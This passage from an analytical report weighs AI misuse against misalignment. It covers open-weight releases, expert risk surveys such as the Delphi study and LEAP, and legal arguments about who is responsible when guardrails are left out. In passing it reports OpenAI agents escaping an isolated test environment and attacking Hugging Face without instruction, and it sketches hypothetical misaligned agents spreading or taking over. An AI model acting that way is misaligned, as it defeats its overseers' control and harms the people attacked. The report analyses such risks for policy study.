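The best recent evidence for open release comes from the attack on Hugging Face. While the company was investigating the breach, closed models' guardrails blocked some of the work, because examining an attack looks much like preparing one. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how the company turned to open-weight models instead. The lack of guardrails that helps attackers also helped Hugging Face investigate the attack. Its chief, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

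Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. He says criminals who hold data to ransom can change tactics in a week, but a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument works best for organisations like his own, which have the staff to use these tools. A developer could also meet part of the need by giving verified defenders a closed model with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, although a company under attack may not have time to apply for access.

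Open weights also have benefits unrelated to security. AISI notes that people can run these models without sending private data to anyone, adapt them to unusual tasks and rely on a version that no company can suddenly change. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

Yann LeCun argues that open release also makes AI safer, because more people examine it. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025) reports a 2025 discussion in which he compared the future of AI models to that of Linux, the open operating system that runs much of the world's computing. The comparison is only partly convincing. A programmer who finds a flaw in Linux can read the faulty code and propose a correction for users to install, but nobody can read a model's billions of numerical weights in that way, and people who want the dangerous version can keep it. LeCun himself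 said that designing guardrails to keep AI from doing intrinsically dangerous things was "not a solved problem".

His argument about power is stronger. He fears a future in which people get all their information through a few companies' assistants, and he wants a wide choice of assistants for the same reason that a country needs a diverse press. Open weights would also reduce the lead over others that a small group relies on in Friederich's takeover scenario, though they would put a dangerous system in more hands. Reducing the lead would help little if a few months were enough to take over.

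The most capable open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the United States should develop safer ones instead of leaving the field to China. Hedlin accepts that people will use open-weight models whatever any one developer does, and wants the models they choose to be safer.

Developers can test in advance how much harm a release might add. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that even this version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI did not consider highly dangerous in biology. That was good evidence for releasing gpt-oss, but it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

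Comparing a new model only with what is already available can also hide a gradual increase in risk. Moonshot said it cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking material so that the model would not push the limits of what freely available models could do. By its own count, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash had already scored 85.7% on the test where K3.1 Pro scored 81%. On that comparison, K3.1 Pro adds little risk. But if every developer measures itself against the latest open-weight model, each release can be slightly more dangerous than the one before, and the total increase can become very large without any single release looking reckless.

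## Estimates of how large each risk is

No AI system has caused a catastrophe, so researchers can't estimate these risks from past cases and instead ask people what they expect. In the most direct recent comparison, experts rated misuse as slightly more likely than misalignment to cause a catastrophe by 2030. In estimates of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, misalignment accounts for at least as much of the risk as misuse. These figures depend heavily on what the researchers asked and how they counted disasters with more than one cause.

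### The Delphi study

The best source for the comparison is a survey of 272 experts by Saeri and colleagues, who work mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland. The survey ran from September to November 2025 and used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030.

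The experts made their estimates for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments keep their existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table gives the average chance of catastrophic harm for the risks most relevant here.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
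|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" is the closest match to misuse, because it covers people who use AI to build or carry out attacks. The fairer comparison is with AI pursuing its own goals, which puts misuse ahead by 21% to about 17%. "Dangerous capabilities" is also at 21%, but it isn't a measure of misalignment, because it covers abilities such as deception and weapons design whether the harm comes from a malicious person, a misaligned system or a plain failure.

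The four-point lead of weapons and cyberattacks over misalignment is small, and the 95% confidence interval for weapons and cyberattacks, 15.1% to 27.5%, includes the figure for misalignment. The two groups of raters also differed, because experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Eighty-four claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and 125 in AI pursuing its own goals. Every expert did, however, choose the three of all 24 risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and misalignment was not among the five most common choices. This supports the same ranking, though it measures worry rather than probability.

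The categories don't match this report's definitions exactly, either. The weapons and cyberattacks category includes the autonomous weapons of national armies, which no chatbot's refusals would affect. Some misuse falls under other categories, such as power centralisation if a company's owners use AI to take over a country. The study also defines misalignment broadly, including systems that conflict with ethical standards. One panellist pointed out that a model may be aligned to its user but not to society. Someone who thinks this way could count a dictator's obedient AI as misaligned, though it is misuse under this report's definitions.

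Losses above $100 billion or a global collapse of democracy counted as "catastrophic", even without mass death. One expert calculated that if a million software engineers who each earned $100,000 lost their jobs for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future that was good overall. The pilot version had set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but Saeri and colleagues raised it because some risks already cost more than that every year. The experts gave all 24 risks, including AI that exposes people to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. They were probably not all thinking of a million deaths.

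The experts expected mitigations to cut the chance of catastrophe by a little under half for both misuse and misalignment. This bears on the omission argument, because if every catastrophe required a missing guardrail, a complete set should bring the chance close to zero. But the survey question did not cover a complete set, and its description of the mitigations was deliberately brief, so some experts may have imagined weak ones. The remaining 12% and 9% therefore show that these experts do not expect merely reasonable efforts to be enough, but not that proper guardrails would fail.

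### Whom the experts hold responsible

The same experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor are for addressing each risk, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily). Developers of general-purpose models received median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, and the experts rated users moderately responsible at most. The experts widely agreed about developers' responsibility for addressing both malicious use and failures of the systems themselves, so they expect developers to prevent harm that somebody else intends.

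Their main reason was that developers' decisions shape everything later. One expert compared AI to social media, where individuals are responsible for sharing misinformation but the platform is the best place to intervene. Saeri and colleagues add that the same model can help with cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons, so one measure built into it can reduce several risks. Customers and users may only be able to act when it is too late.

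Some panellists disagreed. One called regulators "minimally responsible", arguing that a judge is not responsible for crime in the way that a criminal or a maker of lock picks is. Another warned that companies that buy or license a model can ignore effective safety measures. Saeri and colleagues think much of this disagreement is about values, so more data would not settle it.

The ratings give the omission argument some support, since the experts assign the most responsibility for dealing with risks to the people who can install guardrails. But the ratings don't measure who deserves blame after a disaster. They also treat developers as a single group, so a company with strong safeguards gets the same score as a rival with none. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* has no separate actor category for someone who removes the refusals from a downloaded model. The closest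 is probably a developer of specialised AI, a category meant for firms that build systems for particular industries.

Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge as a limit that they did not ask separately who could act, who should act and whose action would make the difference. The practical version of the omission argument depends on the last of these. An expert could rate every developer 5 and still believe that no single developer can change the outcome.

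### Forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year survey that regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The ninth wave, on major risks, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results.

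One question used a much lower threshold than the Delphi study. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would drive an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' medians gives roughly a 31% chance of such an event by 2035, although medians don't combine exactly.

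The forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon. These causes do not divide neatly into misuse and misalignment. An infrastructure error may be a mistake that involves neither. A cyberattack is usually misuse, but OpenAI's agents showed a month after the survey closed that it can also be misalignment. The institute's summary does not list an AI system seeking power among the leading causes.

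The institute also asked about a far worse outcome, in which AI kills more than 10% of the people alive, or about 800 million, within a five-year period. It asked for forecasts under different assumptions about AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, where AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance of such a catastrophe by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, where AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks, the median forecasts rose to 1%, 5% and 10%.

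The pace of progress changes the estimate for 2030 more than tenfold and the later ones fivefold. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to serve as warnings and lead to protective rules first.

This wave's figures do not separate the risk from misuse and the risk from misalignment, but they are useful for checking the Delphi study because they show how quickly estimates fall when the threshold rises. With a threshold of a million deaths or $100 billion, experts gave several separate risks a chance of around 20% each by 2030. With a threshold of 800 million deaths, a different group of experts gave all AI risks together a 1% chance over a similar period, even assuming rapid progress.

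### Opinion in 2021

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked more directly about the split in a 2021 survey, before ChatGPT's release. They sent it to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to imagine that an existential catastrophe had occurred because of AI and divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option. Three of the scenarios involved misaligned systems taking control, suddenly or gradually. The other two were misuse and war.

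The median estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other" it was 20%. When Clarke, Carlier and Schuett added up each person's answers for the three misalignment scenarios, the median total was 50%, four to five times the median for misuse. Part of that gap may come from the list of scenarios, which included three kinds of misalignment and only one of misuse. People who divide a total among options tend to give something to each, so splitting misuse into bioterrorism, cyberattacks and coups might have raised its share.

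Respondents disagreed more than the averages suggest. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. Their median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. About 69% said that since they began working in the field, they had lowered their estimate for the best-known scenario, in which a single superintelligent system takes over.

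The survey also defined an AI catastrophe unusually broadly, as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett confirmed to a reader that this included a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if anyone had built it in time. They thought few respondents had noticed this. The survey is best read as a record of what a worried group of specialists believed in 2021. None of them had seen criminals direct teams of AI agents, or AI agents attack a company without being instructed to.

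### Whether severity and horizon change the ranking

*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, an entry in an essay competition run by the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 12% if someone develops AGI by 2070. The estimate comes from a model of many scenarios that is meant to cover every way AGI could lead to disaster. About 6 percentage points come from people losing control of an AGI, and the other 6 from everything else, including dangers such as war that AI makes worse. Misuse is only part of the second 6 points, so misalignment is probably the larger risk by this estimate.

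The table puts the estimates in order of severity.

| Harm | Source | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion, by 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute | Cyberattacks are among the two most commonly named causes | Not listed as a cause |
| A million deaths, $100 billion or similar damage, by 2030 | Saeri and colleagues | 21% | About 17% |
| Existential catastrophe, if AGI arrives by 2070 | *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* | Some part of 6% | About 6% |
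| Existential catastrophe, if AI causes one | Clarke, Carlier and Schuett | 10 to 12.5% of the total | 50% of the total |

Misalignment appears to matter more as the harm gets worse. This is only suggestive, because the rows come from different people answering different questions in different years, and the two existential estimates are the oldest or the least checked. The Delphi study adds a little evidence from a single survey. Its experts expected false information to do more harm on average than misalignment, but gave it a smaller chance of causing a catastrophe (12.8% against about 17%). In other words, they thought misalignment was more likely to turn out either fairly harmless or terrible.

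There are also reasons to expect this pattern. Very few people want everyone dead. Most attackers want to survive, and they want something from the other survivors, such as money, territory or obedience. A misaligned system that did not need people would not have these reasons to stop short of killing everyone. Scattered survivors might outlast an epidemic once its makers could do nothing more, but a system far more capable than people could keep looking for them. This reasoning assumes that such a system is possible, and somebody who doubts that should expect misuse or war to be the largest risk at every level of severity.

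A longer horizon probably also increases misalignment's share of the risk. There are already people who want to do harm and models that can help them, whereas a takeover needs systems much more capable than today's. A survey that stops at 2030 leaves out most of the period in which a takeover could happen. In LEAP's rapid scenario, nine of the ten percentage points of risk this century come after 2030. The horizon matters less if progress is fast, because a system capable of a takeover might then exist within the five years the Delphi experts considered. LEAP's 1% for 2030 suggests its experts did not rule out a very large disaster by then.

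### Why the shares cannot simply be compared

Suppose the total risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, of which 4 percentage points come from misuse alone, 3 from misalignment alone, and 3 from catastrophes that require both. Misuse alone would be enough if a terrorist made a virus with the help of a model that worked exactly as designed. Both would be needed if a criminal told an agent to shut down one power company and the agent spread to every grid on the continent because it had learned to treat any resistance as an obstacle. That attack would never start without the criminal and would stay small if the agent were aligned.

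Ending all misuse would remove 4 + 3 = 7 points of risk, and ending all misalignment would remove 3 + 3 = 6. These add up to 13, more than the total risk of 10 points, because the 3 points that need both causes are counted twice. Removing either cause would prevent them.

A survey that assigns each catastrophe to only one category hides this. One expert might count the joint cases as misuse, since a person started them, and report 7 points for misuse and 3 for misalignment. Another might count them as misalignment, since the deaths came from what the agent did unprompted, and report 4 and 6. They would appear to disagree about which danger is larger, even though they expect the same disasters. Differing definitions of misuse cause the same problem for catastrophes that result from carelessness.

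The total can also be too low. Suppose instead that in the last 3 points either cause would be enough to cause a catastrophe by itself, because a terrorist is about to release a virus and a misaligned system would do something equally deadly a year later. Ending misuse then removes only 4 points and ending misalignment only 3. These add up to 7, although ending both would remove all 10.

The useful number for a government with a limited budget is how much risk a particular measure would remove, which depends on what else has been done. In the original example, halving misuse removes 3.5 points of risk. Halving misalignment removes 3 points on its own, but only 2.25 if misuse has already been halved, because that has already prevented some of the cases that involve both.

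The Delphi figures have this problem on a larger scale. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) warns against adding them up, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. Eighteen of the risks each have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, so their sum would be at least 180%. Competitive dynamics is the clearest case of overlap. A race between developers does harm mainly through the release of systems that are misused or misaligned, so most of its 16.6% must already be counted in other rows.

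Omitted guardrails overlap with the other causes in the same way. Better guardrails might have removed all 10 points in the example even if ending misuse would remove 7 of them, since a single attack can need both a person who wants to do harm and a model that fails to stop them. The relative size of misuse and misalignment therefore neither proves nor refutes the omission argument, which has to be tested with evidence about what guardrails can prevent.

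LEAP's respondents faced a similar problem when estimating AI's share of global catastrophic risk. For example, a nuclear war in which both sides used AI to choose targets could be counted as either an AI catastrophe or a nuclear one. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk this century to AI if it progresses rapidly, and roughly 30% if it progresses slowly. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others thought the main dangers unrelated to AI would remain serious on their own.

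### What expert judgement can show

Saeri and colleagues note that the Delphi figures measure what experts believe, and warn that experts on AI risk have no proven record as forecasters. People who volunteer for such a survey may also be more worried than their peers. In earlier research on long-range forecasting, specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters did. The Delphi panel could draw on past cases for some risks, such as cybercrime, but it disagreed more about misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no such cases.

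People can discuss AI risk together and still disagree widely about its size. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 forecasters and specialists, some concerned about AI and some sceptical. The concerned group gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Events are unlikely to show who was right. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to revise their estimates. Reaching 2100 without one would only weakly favour the sceptics, because that outcome is about 1.25 times as likely on their view (99.88%) as on the concerned group's (80%).

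Forecasts of smaller and earlier events are easier to check. LEAP's experts predicted that Americans would report $25 billion of cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. Anyone will be able to compare those forecasts with the official annual count. Misalignment has no similar count, so forecasts of misuse will probably improve sooner.

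In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are famous problems in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. The experts were right to think this more likely than not, but it happened about 14 years before the deadline. If they have underestimated the speed of progress in general, their forecasts for the rapid scenario deserve more weight than those for the slow one.

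Both recent surveys are also slightly out of date. The Delphi study ended in November 2025 and LEAP's ninth wave closed on 10 June 2026, so neither survey's respondents knew about the attack on Hugging Face that July, which would probably have made them more worried about misalignment. They also did not know how good the open-weight models of late 2026 would be at hacking, which would probably have made them more worried about misuse.

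Even if nobody can test experts' percentages, experts can still explain how a disaster might happen, and others can test their reasoning. Agreement among experts is some evidence that a risk is worth taking seriously, but much weaker evidence about which risk is larger. Saeri and colleagues found their results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", so the two could differ by up to a factor of ten. If the experts had overestimated both risks tenfold, misuse would still have about a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and misalignment a little less. But if they had overestimated misuse by only a third and judged misalignment correctly, misalignment would be the larger risk.

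## Who is responsible when guardrails are left out

The omission argument doesn't depend on any forecast. In full, it makes four claims, each resting on the one before:

1. Behind every AI catastrophe is someone who left out a guardrail that would have prevented it.
2. That person is the cause of the catastrophe.
3. The catastrophe is therefore misuse, not a failure of the technology.
4. Standards that bind every developer are therefore unnecessary, because careful developers have nothing to fix and careless ones bear the blame.

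Sam Altman's 2023 remarks about people who skip safety limits come close to the first two claims. The last two claims matter more for policy but are weaker.

### When no adequate guardrail exists

Nobody can leave out a measure that does not exist. A doctor who lost a patient to an infected wound in 1900 did not omit penicillin, because nobody had discovered it yet.

Some AI risks have no reliable guardrail. No classifier can reliably tell a vaccine laboratory's request from an identical one sent by a weapons programme. Alignment training often fails to carry over to new situations, and developers cannot be sure in advance where it will fail. A company could use every method known to work, run every test it could think of, and still release a model that does something terrible in a situation nobody had tested.

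A defender of the claim can reply that one more test, aimed at that situation, would have caught the problem. But people can say this after any disaster in any industry, because by then they know which test was needed. If every failure counts as proof of an omission, no failure can disprove the claim, and it doesn't help a developer decide what to do beforehand.

A better reply is that a developer who can't make a model safe can decline to release it, which is also a guardrail. Krueger made a similar point in the discussion of his post on accidents and misuse, writing that people who coordinated effectively could forgo dangerous technologies more or less indefinitely. This reply preserves the claim but changes who is to blame. Nobody yet knows how to make the most capable models reliably safe, so every company that releases one has left out the guardrail of not releasing it, however many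 classifiers it runs. The claim then supports a halt to development and no longer excuses careful developers.

The claim looks right as it stands for the attack on Hugging Face. *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) announced in August that 15 states were demanding answers from the company. The letter to OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, 2026) complains that the company let an agent run without its usual classifiers and failed to confirm that the test environment was isolated. OpenAI already had the classifiers, so faulting it for leaving them out does not rely on hindsight. The complaint about isolation is less clear, because the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws that a more careful check might also have missed.

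### The last cause and the earlier ones

A fire needs a spark, fuel and oxygen, but people usually name only the spark as its cause. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré examined how people make such choices. One of their examples is a gardener who fails to water the flowers, which then die. Any neighbour could have watered them, but people say the gardener's failure killed the flowers because watering them was the gardener's job.

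This supports the omission argument up to a point, since it means that leaving something out can be a cause. But it also means that an omission counts as a cause only if the person was supposed to do what they left out. If no law, contract or settled practice specifies which guardrails a model needs, people will disagree about who omitted one.

Hart and Honoré also held that a later person's free, deliberate and informed act usually breaks the causal chain between an earlier person's conduct and the harm. On this view, if a terrorist uses an unguarded model to make a weapon and kills people with it, the terrorist caused the deaths and the developer only provided an opportunity. The omission argument depends on the opposite conclusion, that the harm traces back past the terrorist to the developer.

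An English case from 1948 provides an exception that helps the argument. A decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the door unlocked, and a thief took the owner's jewellery. The court held the decorator liable, even though the thief had acted freely, because the point of locking a door is to keep thieves out. Similarly, refusals and classifiers exist to stop malicious users, so a developer who omits them has a poor excuse when a malicious user causes harm.

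When a misaligned system causes harm, no terrorist has intervened between the developer's decisions and the result. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that responsibility requires intention, moral understanding and the capacity to repair a wrong, and that AI systems have none of these. In their view, institutions that blame an AI system escape scrutiny for their own decisions. The omission argument is right on this point, because only people can answer for a decision to release a model untested. The argument that someone's omission caused the harm is therefore more convincing for misalignment than for misuse, which is awkward for anyone who attributes all the harm to misuse.

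Killoran and Park don't think people should simply stop blaming AI, because such complaints can help investigators find out what went wrong. A patient who says "I don't know how it works" may be pointing to a system that nobody explained properly. One who says "I couldn't change what it decided" may be pointing to a hospital that gave up too much control.

The second claim is weak because it treats one person as *the* cause. The April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people, is an example, though on a much smaller scale than a catastrophe. EIN Presswire's *LAWSUIT* (2026) reports that the widow of one victim is suing both OpenAI and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner. According to her complaint, ChatGPT gave him tactical advice, and he got his guns from his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy. Ikner pleaded not guilty. If the allegations are true, the shooting had at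 least three causes: the gunman's decision, his access to guns and ChatGPT's advice. Removing any of them might have prevented the shooting or made it less deadly.

Even within one company, it can be hard to say who omitted the guardrail. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in a 1980 article about public officials. When many officials contribute to a decision, each can blame the others. Thompson rejected both blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole. He wanted to judge each official by what that person contributed, knew and was free to do.

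Several groups at OpenAI contributed to the July attack, from the people who left the classifiers off to the leaders who missed the warnings. Perhaps none of them made a decision that looked dangerous by itself. Several of them can still be at fault under Thompson's method, to different degrees, but the method won't identify the single culprit that the omission argument assumes.

### Why blame is not a fixed sum

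Blaming one party does not mean letting another off, though people often talk as if there were only so much blame to go round. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman compared this mistake in 1985 to dividing a pie, where each slice gets smaller as more people share it. Suppose a developer skips a security check, and thieves copy its model and use it to poison a city's water. The developer's degree of fault depends on what it did, what it could have foreseen and whether it was free to act otherwise. Those facts stay the same if detectives later find that a corrupt official also helped the thieves.

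Other causes sometimes reduce a person's contribution to a disaster. If skipping the check was enough to cause the disaster, the developer's contribution stays the same even if some other failure would also have been enough. If the disaster needed two failures at once, each contributed only part of it, and the developer's contribution is reduced equally whether the other failure was a power cut or another person's wrongdoing.

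Compensation has to add up to what the victim lost, so the more one defendant pays, the less the others owe. This gives companies in court a good reason to blame each other. People can easily mistake this dispute over how much each company pays for a dispute over who did wrong.

The omission argument wrongly shifts blame from the careful developer to the careless one, when both can be at fault. A company with better guardrails than its rivals can still be at fault for lobbying against rules, publishing a dangerous method or starting the race that made a rival careless. The experts in the Delphi study rated both developers and governments highly responsible for the same risks.

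Some scientists pass responsibility on in a different way, by saying that their job is to make discoveries and that governments and police should deal with misuse. The philosopher Thomas Douglas (2014) calls this view "scientific isolationism". He finds that its most promising defence appeals to a division of moral labour, in which different people look after different moral concerns. But he argues that even this defence supports only a very weak version of the view, with little practical importance for research that people could use for harm. The same objection applies to a developer who publishes a model's weights and regards everything that happens afterwards as someone else's responsibility, although the developer has a better excuse if someone else is actually dealing with misuse.

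### Negligence without malice

The third claim fails because misuse requires someone who wanted the harm, and people leave out guardrails for many other reasons. American criminal law often distinguishes four levels of fault, and leaving out guardrails can fall under any of them.

| Hypothetical case | What the person wants | Level of fault |
|---|---|---|
| A cult retrains a downloaded model to help it spread a disease | Mass death | Purpose |
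| A seller strips out a model's refusals and markets it to ransomware gangs | Money from customers he knows to be criminals | Knowledge |
| A company skips a test that its own engineers call essential | To launch before a rival | Recklessness |
| A hobbyist removes refusals to write crime fiction, then shares the model without thinking about who might download it | Better fiction | Negligence, if a sensible person would have seen the danger |

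The cult is misusing AI, and the seller is at least helping others to misuse it. The company and the hobbyist are doing neither, although the company may deserve a great deal of blame. OpenAI's conduct in July belongs near the bottom of the table, since OpenAI wanted to measure its models' abilities and nobody accuses it of wanting to attack Hugging Face.

Hidden negligence should be called negligence, because calling it misuse leads to the wrong remedy. Vetting customers and catching criminals works against people who want to do harm. A company that skips testing needs a rule that makes testing compulsory and an inspector who checks that it was done. Its managers might even welcome the rule if it also slowed down their rival.

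### How the law treats makers

Under American product law, a maker can be liable when people use its product in ways it did not intend, if that use was reasonably foreseeable. Florida, the first state to sue OpenAI, relies partly on this idea. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, alleges that ChatGPT is less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, that safer designs were feasible, and that OpenAI had a duty to warn people about dangers from unintended uses as well as intended ones. The state also seeks to hold Altman personally liable.

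The complaint calls OpenAI's carelessness "a substantial factor" in the deaths, which leaves room for a gunman to be a cause too. It also cites statements by OpenAI and Altman that AI could lead to human extinction as evidence that they knew the technology was dangerous and released it anyway. Using such warnings as evidence may discourage other companies from being frank about the risks.

OpenAI's defence resembles Hart and Honoré's principle about free acts. The company told CNN that ChatGPT was "not responsible" for the FSU shooting because it had given widely available factual answers and had not encouraged anything illegal (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*). In court, OpenAI added that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).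 It has also argued that ChatGPT is not a product, which would defeat the defective design claim (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The victims' families and survivors amended their suits, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended suits too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

OpenAI will find it harder to claim that it could not have known in the case of a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, which killed eight people in February 2026. Gold reports that OpenAI's staff had flagged the shooter's account internally, and that Altman apologised in April because the company had not alerted the authorities. Seven victims' families are suing. The omission argument is usually made about developers who have no guardrail, but here a guardrail detected a problem and the company did not report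 it to the police. If courts hold companies liable mainly for what they knew, a company that monitors its users closely could be easier to sue than one that does not monitor them at all. Courts can reduce this problem by also asking what a company should have known.

#### The comparison with gun makers

American gun makers have much stronger protection than OpenAI is asking courts to recognise. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act (2005) blocks most lawsuits against them over crimes other people commit with their guns. Even a suit over a design defect fails if someone fired the gun in a deliberate crime, because the Act counts that crime as the sole legal cause of the injury. Congress in effect wrote a strict version of Hart and Honoré's principle into law.

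The Supreme Court applied the Act in 2025, in Mexico's suit against American gun makers over weapons that had reached drug cartels. The justices unanimously held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers aided illegal sales. Knowing that some dealers were breaking the law and failing to stop them was not enough. A developer that merely fails to add guardrails might make a similar defence against a claim that it aided a crime, though not necessarily against a claim of negligence.

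The law is stricter with people who do help. Kaiserman (2021), in *Against Accomplice Liability*, cites an English statute of 1861 under which anyone who aids a serious crime can face the same trial and punishment as the person who committed it. Kaiserman would abolish this kind of liability. It generally requires more than carelessness, so it fits the seller in the table much better than the hobbyist. Gold reports that Florida's attorney general is nevertheless investigating whether OpenAI "bears criminal responsibility" for the FSU shooting.

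The comparison with gun makers fits some AI developers better than others. A gun maker doesn't know what a customer plans to do with a gun. OpenAI receives every message that a ChatGPT user sends, so it is more like a shop assistant who sells ammunition to a man while he describes his plan. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act does not protect a seller who supplies a gun to someone the seller should know is likely to misuse it. A developer that publishes a model's weights is more like the gun maker, since it can't see what people do with their copies.

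Legal protection doesn't settle the moral question either, because a designer who has broken no law can still be troubled by some uses of his work. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* quotes Mikhail Kalashnikov, who designed the AK-47 rifle, as telling The Times in 2006 that he did not worry when people used his guns for national liberation or defence, but was "very distressed and upset" to see them kill peaceful people.

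#### The states' suits and the proposed shields

On 14 October 2026, eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts. The central allegation is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). The allegations are unproven. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it would keep improving its safeguards, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

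Consumer law lets states avoid some of the difficulty of proving causation. To win penalties for deception, a state can focus on whether what the company told its customers was misleading, without proving that a chatbot caused a particular shooting. But this approach works best against companies that make promises, and is weaker against someone who posts an altered model online labeled "no safety features", because that person has misled nobody.

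*8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (Report, 2026) reports that the states also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. This demand is the part of the suits most relevant to catastrophic risk, but a court order against OpenAI would leave Google, Moonshot and every other developer free to develop such models. OpenAI says it would like to work with the states on "realistic" policies for the whole industry.

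Some legislators have proposed the opposite approach: protecting developers from lawsuits if they take certain precautions. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have given developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage if an independent body had certified their model. The RISE Act, a federal bill from the same year, would protect developers from many lawsuits over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make with AI, if the developers publish details of how their models work.

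A shield of this kind rewards developers for adding guardrails and lets them know in advance how much is enough. It makes sense only if the omission argument's first claim, that every catastrophe involves an omitted guardrail, is false. Otherwise, a developer with a full set of guardrails would never need protection from a lawsuit over a catastrophe. If the required precautions turn out to be too weak, the victims of a disaster would have nobody to sue. The shield also attracts only developers who fear American courts.

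### Why common standards would still be needed

Even if every catastrophe could be traced to one person who left out a guardrail, that would be an argument for common standards. Voluntary measures restrain only the developers who adopt them, and this person did not. Somebody else would have to require the guardrail or remove the person's ability to omit it.

When the harm is so large, blaming people afterwards is a poor substitute for preventing it, partly because some of those responsible might be dead. The threat of a lawsuit is also a limited deterrent, because a company can't lose more than it has and a hobbyist has almost nothing to lose. American regulators commonly value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so a million deaths would come to over $10 trillion. According to Florida's complaint, OpenAI is worth a little over $850 billion, less than a tenth of that sum.

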